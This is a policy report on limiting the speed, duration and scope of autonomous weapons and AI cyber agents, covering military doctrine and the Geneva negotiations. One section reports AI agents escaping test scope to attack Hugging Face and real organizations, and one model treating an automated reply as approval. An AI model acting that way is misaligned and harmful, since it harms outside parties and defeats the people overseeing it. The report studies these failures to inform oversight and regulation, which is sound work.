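Suppose a team has an evaluation of 1 and rivals are breaking into one of its programs every round. If it does nothing, it scores 100 a round. If it installs a successful repair, it scores nothing in the first round and 200 in each later one, so it breaks even after two rounds and is ahead after three. If nobody is attacking the program, the repair loses the team 200 points. A machine that repaired everything as fast as possible would therefore have done badly, even though reacting quickly was the purpose of the contest.

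Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize despite a fault partway through. It then came last in a contest against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference. The Cyber Grand Challenge is good evidence that machines can attack and defend at high tempo within a narrow scope. But all seven machines kept to the same boundary, so it couldn't test whether a defender who stays within a boundary loses to an attacker who ignores it.

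DARPA's next such contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, focused on finding and repairing flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average, which was slow by the standards of 2016. But when a repair is due within hours, that speed still leaves maintainers most of that time to review it.

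Governments have since moved from contests to using AI in cyber defence. Two British pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reports that the FBI began a 90-day campaign in November 2026 to help organizations resist AI-driven attacks, with "Defend at machine speed" first on its list.

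### Who may act in other people's networks?

American military doctrine uses a similar term with a different meaning. In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement". Its premise is that adversaries constantly probe American networks, so American forces should constantly operate against those adversaries, including on foreign networks, instead of waiting for a major attack.

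The strategy describes how often the forces act, whereas persistence in this report means how long a machine's authority lasts without renewal. If a year-long campaign ran on 365 separate one-day approvals, each machine's persistence would be one day. Cyber Command reportedly cut off a Russian propaganda company's internet access around the American elections of November 2018. That operation was part of a continuing campaign, but it had one target and lasted a few days.

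Private companies in the United States have no right to strike back, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission, even if that computer is attacking them. The military's authority is harder to establish because the main documents are secret. In 2013 *The Guardian* published a leaked directive that President Obama had signed the year before. It generally required the president to approve operations with significant consequences. In an emergency that left no time to ask him, the defence secretary could act alone, but only if the action was unlikely to have significant consequences, was not meant to kill, and was limited in size, scope and duration to what the threat required.

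President Trump replaced that directive in 2018 with a classified memorandum that reportedly made it easier to delegate decisions to the defence secretary. The same year, Congress allowed the president and defence secretary to authorize Cyber Command to act in foreign networks against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if that country is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks. This condition depends on the attacks' duration rather than their speed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so its limits on time and area don't apply to them. None of these public documents establishes whether software may ever act abroad without a person approving the action.

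Japan has been more open. A 2025 law lets its police and armed forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. An independent commission must normally approve this first, but if there is no time, officials may act and report to it afterwards. The exception delays the review but does not change the list of permitted targets.

### Do AI agents stay within their scope?

A rule confining software to its owner's network protects other people only if the software follows it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to its production database, according to ITPro. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

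According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Even a slow agent can take many unreviewed actions in a week. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, including the Hugging Face attack.

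AISI had a similar failure in one of its own tests that month. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but AISI had also given the agents live internet access.

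In September AISI published a more controlled test of GPT-6 Astra, run entirely in simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

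GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An officer who renews a gun's authority to fire without looking creates the same problem.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, finds the model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Both results could be right, because the tests were different and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently if it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI concedes in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

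All of these were civilian models in tests that asked them to attack something. The results are weak evidence about a ship's gun, whose software can misidentify an aircraft but can't plan an attack on a port. They are more relevant to military cyber agents, or to an AI that plans an air campaign, if armed forces build these from similar models. None of the agents faced a fast adversary, so the wider scope came from how they pursued their goals.

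Instructions alone are a weak limit on the scope of such systems. A commander would also want barriers outside the model, such as passwords that open only the defender's own machines or a separate computer that rejects any target not on a list. The Hugging Face attack shows that barriers can also fail, and AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less dependable as models improve. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for "real-time oversight", saying that detecting an incident afterwards isn't enough. Such oversight is difficult at machine speed unless other software does some of the monitoring.

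## Can rules limit duration and breadth while speed rises?

The best-known rules and draft rules for autonomous weapons restrict how long a weapon may act and what it may attack, but they set no maximum speed. This is true of the Pentagon's directive, the treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants, and the main draft from three years of talks in Geneva. These rules would therefore allow tempo to rise while persistence and scope stay limited. It is less clear whether a country could safely keep to such limits against an enemy that ignored them.

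### What the texts limit

The Pentagon's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, lets commanders choose the period and area within which a weapon must finish its engagements. This requirement alone would not stop a commander from having a weapon search 10,000 square kilometres for a month.

Speed matters only in the exemption from senior review for supervised defences against fast or massed attacks. Those weapons must still meet the requirement on time and area. The 2023 revision also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Their supervisors may be far away, and an enemy could cut their link to the weapons. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 may change any of these terms.

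The ICRC would go further. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and on those that target people. For all others, it wanted limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wanted armed forces to use them only where there are no civilians, and under the supervision of a person who can intervene in time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025 and since updated, keeps these proposals and adds that some weapons may need to destroy or disable themselves.

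The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) has a similar list. States "should" limit the scale of a weapon's operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself. The weapon should also be unable to change the main terms of its mission without human involvement, for example by learning as it operates.

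| Text | Tempo | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) | No limit; lighter review for some fast defences | A period that matches the commander's intentions | An area that matches those intentions; fast-defence exception covers objects only |
| ICRC proposals | No direct limit; a person must be able to intervene in time | Limits on duration | No human targets; military objects only; limits on area and scale |
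| Geneva draft (December 2025) | No direct limit; timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | Limits on duration and number of engagements | Limits on target types; a defined perimeter |

None of the three sets a limit in hours or kilometres. The treaty rules for scattered land mines do, but a single limit would be harder to choose for autonomous weapons, because a week may be reasonable for a gun on a warship and reckless for a drone near a town. A treaty could instead require every order that activates a weapon to state an expiry time, an area and a maximum number of engagements, and let the commander set the values.

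The ICRC's demand for timely intervention could limit how fast weapons may operate, depending on how lawyers read it. If a person must be able to stop each shot, a ship's gun in automatic mode would often fail. If a person only has to be able to stop the weapon, the gun would pass, since an operator can stop it after the first burst. The second reading would allow weapons to operate at machine speed as long as someone is watching.

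### Why a judgement about an attack goes stale

The limits on duration and area come from the duties that the laws of war place on the person who orders an attack. That person must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and must take precautions to reduce civilian harm. The ICRC argues that only people can make these judgements and that the judgements depend on the circumstances of each attack.

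The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC therefore concludes that the user has to judge every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

A small calculation illustrates why this gets harder. Suppose that in any one hour there is a 2% chance that something happens in a given district to make an attack there unlawful, such as a column of refugees arriving. If the chances are independent, then

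chance that the judgement still holds everywhere = 0.98^(hours × districts)

| Area covered | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 district | 98% | 92% | 62% |
| 10 districts | 82% | 45% | Under 1% |

The formula multiplies duration by area, so a commander who wants to cover ten times the area has to accept about a tenth of the duration for the same confidence. It doesn't include the weapon's reaction time. If anything, a weapon that strikes one second after recognizing a target leaves less time for the situation to change than one that takes a minute.

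The type of target determines how long a judgement about it stays valid. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, with objects like a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers.

If the chance of a relevant change over open sea were 0.01% an hour instead of 2%, a commander could leave the weapon active for 200 hours and still be 98% confident that nothing relevant had changed. A narrow list of targets can therefore justify a longer duration. Renewal can too, if the officer has fresh information, because the risk of change starts accumulating afresh after each proper check.

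A soldier, by contrast, can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, so even a very short time limit may be too long. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not carry a serious risk of breaking the law. This is its main legal reason for wanting to ban these weapons rather than limit their use.

Opponents of new rules can answer that the law has never demanded certainty. An artillery shell may also hit someone who walked into the street after the crew fired, and commanders already have to weigh such risks. But this argument is much weaker for a weapon that picks its own aim point three days after launch than for a shell that flies for a minute or so toward a point somebody chose.

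### What happened to the list in Geneva

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Its expert group had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group's task was to write elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

The text changed a good deal after December. A draft report from July 2026, before the final session, still had specific measures for human control, according to the ICRC, but it had dropped one limit on scope, the provision restricting these weapons to military objectives by nature.

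On 3 September, the day before the deadline, the chair presented another version. The UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. Some delegations would not accept "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening. The next day the group agreed to "stop the clock" to finish, and it adopted the report that night.

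Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The adopted version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria complained at a later meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

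It is uncertain whether the list of target types, duration, area and number of engagements survived in the final report. Human Rights Watch doesn't include it among the cuts. The chair told the later meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, but he didn't mention time or area. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still discussing a paragraph on mission parameters, a subject that came directly after the list in the December draft. This suggests that the passage survived in some form, but it doesn't show whether those four limits did. The final report, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would settle the matter. Until someone has checked the list against it, it would be a mistake to cite the December draft as agreed.

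The loss of "predictability" could matter as much as what happened to the list. A limit on target types works only if the weapon attacks only those types, and its users can't know whether it will unless they can predict what it will match. The December draft did separately prohibit using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted report restricts systems that can't comply with the law.

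In the UN's transcript of 4 September, the chair also explains how the group understood "specific group of targets" in its definition. The phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category still counts as autonomous. This is close to the distinction between approving eight tracks on a ship's screen and approving everything that comes from the north-east. The definition also depends on what a system can do rather than its main purpose, so a defensive role does not exempt a gun.

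Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. It understood the paragraph on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person had authorized earlier. It also said the references to control do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase. On this reading, a defensive system can fire at machine speed under standing authority, as long as a person set the terms of that authority.

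### Who wants binding rules

The report is not a treaty, although World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* called it the first global accord on autonomous weapons. The report left the question of a treaty to a review conference of the whole convention in November 2026. Before that conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

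After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that a group of experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The members therefore have until 2028 to decide whether the rules will be binding, and they may not agree.

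Most members of the convention want binding rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 voting members, according to Human Rights Watch. In November, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states were pushing for a treaty and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Austria argued that ten years of discussion had produced enough material and that another mandate to discuss would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

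Russia told the UN preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wants each state to choose its form. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China supports developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, which left open whether it would support a binding treaty.

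The United States holds that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in ThePrint in March. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, adds that American delegations have consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control". They rely instead on principles that the United States helped to write and the group adopted in 2019, under which people can't pass their legal responsibility to machines.

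The American position is less clear than the Russian one, because the Pentagon already requires its own weapons to operate within limits of time and area. The United States seems to object more to a binding text and to the word "control" than to those two limits. If so, states might more easily agree to set a duration and an area for each use than to define human control. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time, and a treaty would take that freedom away.

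### What a defender loses by complying alone

Militaries usually object that a rival who ignores such limits will gain an advantage. The worry has some basis, since activists told AP that drones able to choose their own targets have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

The objection can't excuse a country from existing law, which imposes a duty to spare civilians even if the enemy ignores it. If the ICRC is right that a commander can't lawfully judge strikes a week ahead over a busy province, that limit applies whatever the other side does. A government can reasonably use the objection only against limits that go further than existing law, such as a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

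How much a state risks by complying with a limit when its adversary doesn't is very different for tempo, persistence and scope. Suppose a treaty limited tempo by requiring a person to approve every shot. In the earlier example of a ship facing eight fast missiles, one officer had time for three approvals. The other five missiles would get through, and the ship could be lost in half a minute, unless it had more warning or more officers.

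A rule on persistence is much less of a burden where people are beside the weapon. A crew can renew a gun's authority every few hours with a few minutes of an officer's time and no loss of the gun's cover. The burden is greater for weapons that operate far away or underwater, which might have to return or shut down when they lose contact.

In a long war, the objection is strongest when applied to scope. Suppose 50 missile launchers appear at once and stay in the open for ten minutes. If 20 officers each need two minutes to check a launcher, they finish within six minutes, which leaves four for the strikes. If jamming then cuts the link to 60% of the weapons overhead, a defender that requires approval loses its chance to strike 30 of the launchers, while a rival whose weapons select their own targets would still attack all 50. If each launcher fires eight missiles and each missile takes two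 interceptors to stop, the defender could use up 480 interceptors in one night on the launchers it missed.

But the rival would also hit about ten harmless lorries if 1,000 were within reach and its classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them. And the ICRC's limits are less strict than a rule requiring approval for every strike. A missile launcher is a military object by nature, so under those limits a weapon might still attack one by itself in an area without civilians, for a limited time. If ten of the 30 launchers were near towns, the defender would lose its chance to hit those ten.

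To stop a fast missile, a defender needs a fast defence or earlier warning. But it doesn't need a drone with week-long permission to attack any vehicle just because the enemy has one, since a gun with a narrow target profile can shoot the enemy's drone down. An enemy that widens the scope of its weapons becomes more dangerous, mainly to civilians, but that doesn't by itself make a wider scope useful to the defender.

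An enemy that lets one officer supervise many drones may be able to field more weapons. If the defender needs a pilot for every drone and the enemy needs one officer per hundred, then with 1,000 people each, the defender can fly 1,000 drones and the enemy 100,000, a difference the defender could not ignore.

Limits on duration and area don't require a pilot for every drone. If an officer spends two minutes renewing each weapon's authority every four hours, and officers work eight-hour shifts, one officer can cover 40 weapons around the clock. A thousand officers could then keep 40,000 in use, which would cut the enemy's advantage from 100:1 to 2.5:1. But nobody could do these checks well for eight hours without a break.

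Armed forces have restrained themselves without a treaty. The ICRC finds that they limit autonomous weapons to narrow lists of targets, use them mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always have someone supervising who can intervene. Self-interest is presumably part of the reason, since a weapon with wide scope also endangers its own side's aircraft. But the ICRC also sees these constraints loosening, so self-interest may not be enough to preserve them.

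### What outsiders can check

A country might accept limits if it could verify that its rivals kept them. Verification is difficult because treaties limit what a weapon is permitted to do, and an inspector can mostly see only what it is able to do. The size of a drone's fuel tank indicates how long the drone can fly, but not how long it is permitted to attack, and its owner could change the software an hour after the inspector left.

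Some physical features do set upper bounds:

| Limit | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fuel, battery life, a timer that disables the weapon | A shorter limit set in software; refuelling |
| Area | Range; where fixed weapons stand | A boundary drawn in software |
| Number of engagements | Size of the magazine | Reloading |
| Target types | Sensor and warhead, roughly | The target profile itself |
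| Tempo | Rate of fire in tests or combat | Whether a person approved each shot |

One component can limit both duration and breadth. In still air, a drone that flies at 20 metres per second on a 30-minute battery can't attack anything more than 36 kilometres from its launch point. If it carries a single warhead, it can attack only once. An inspector could check these limits with a stopwatch and a tape measure. This approach is less useful for long-range drones, whose owners have good reasons to want large fuel tanks, and for a ship's gun, which draws power from the ship for months. The gun's observable limit is its range of a few kilometres.

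Target profiles are the hardest to check because they exist only in software, and states guard that software closely. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye insisted before the report's adoption that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. The GGE on LAWS's December draft proposed that states review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, but did not provide for inspectors.

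Logs could help after the event. In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states record each engagement and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the record with a treaty body. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the record. It reveals nothing about the contents, but changing a single entry would produce a different code. If a weapon hit a hospital, the state could hand over the record, and investigators could confirm that nobody had altered it since the deposit. They could then see when a person last renewed the weapon's authority, which area it covered and how many times the weapon had fired.

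A dishonest state could still deposit a false record, or none. Investigators could check a record against wreckage, satellite pictures and the pattern of strikes. A drone that comes down 200 kilometres outside its declared area is good evidence that its owner broke a limit on area. But a strike on the wrong lorry inside that area could come from a forbidden target profile, a faulty classifier or a human mistake, and the wreckage would look the same in all three cases.
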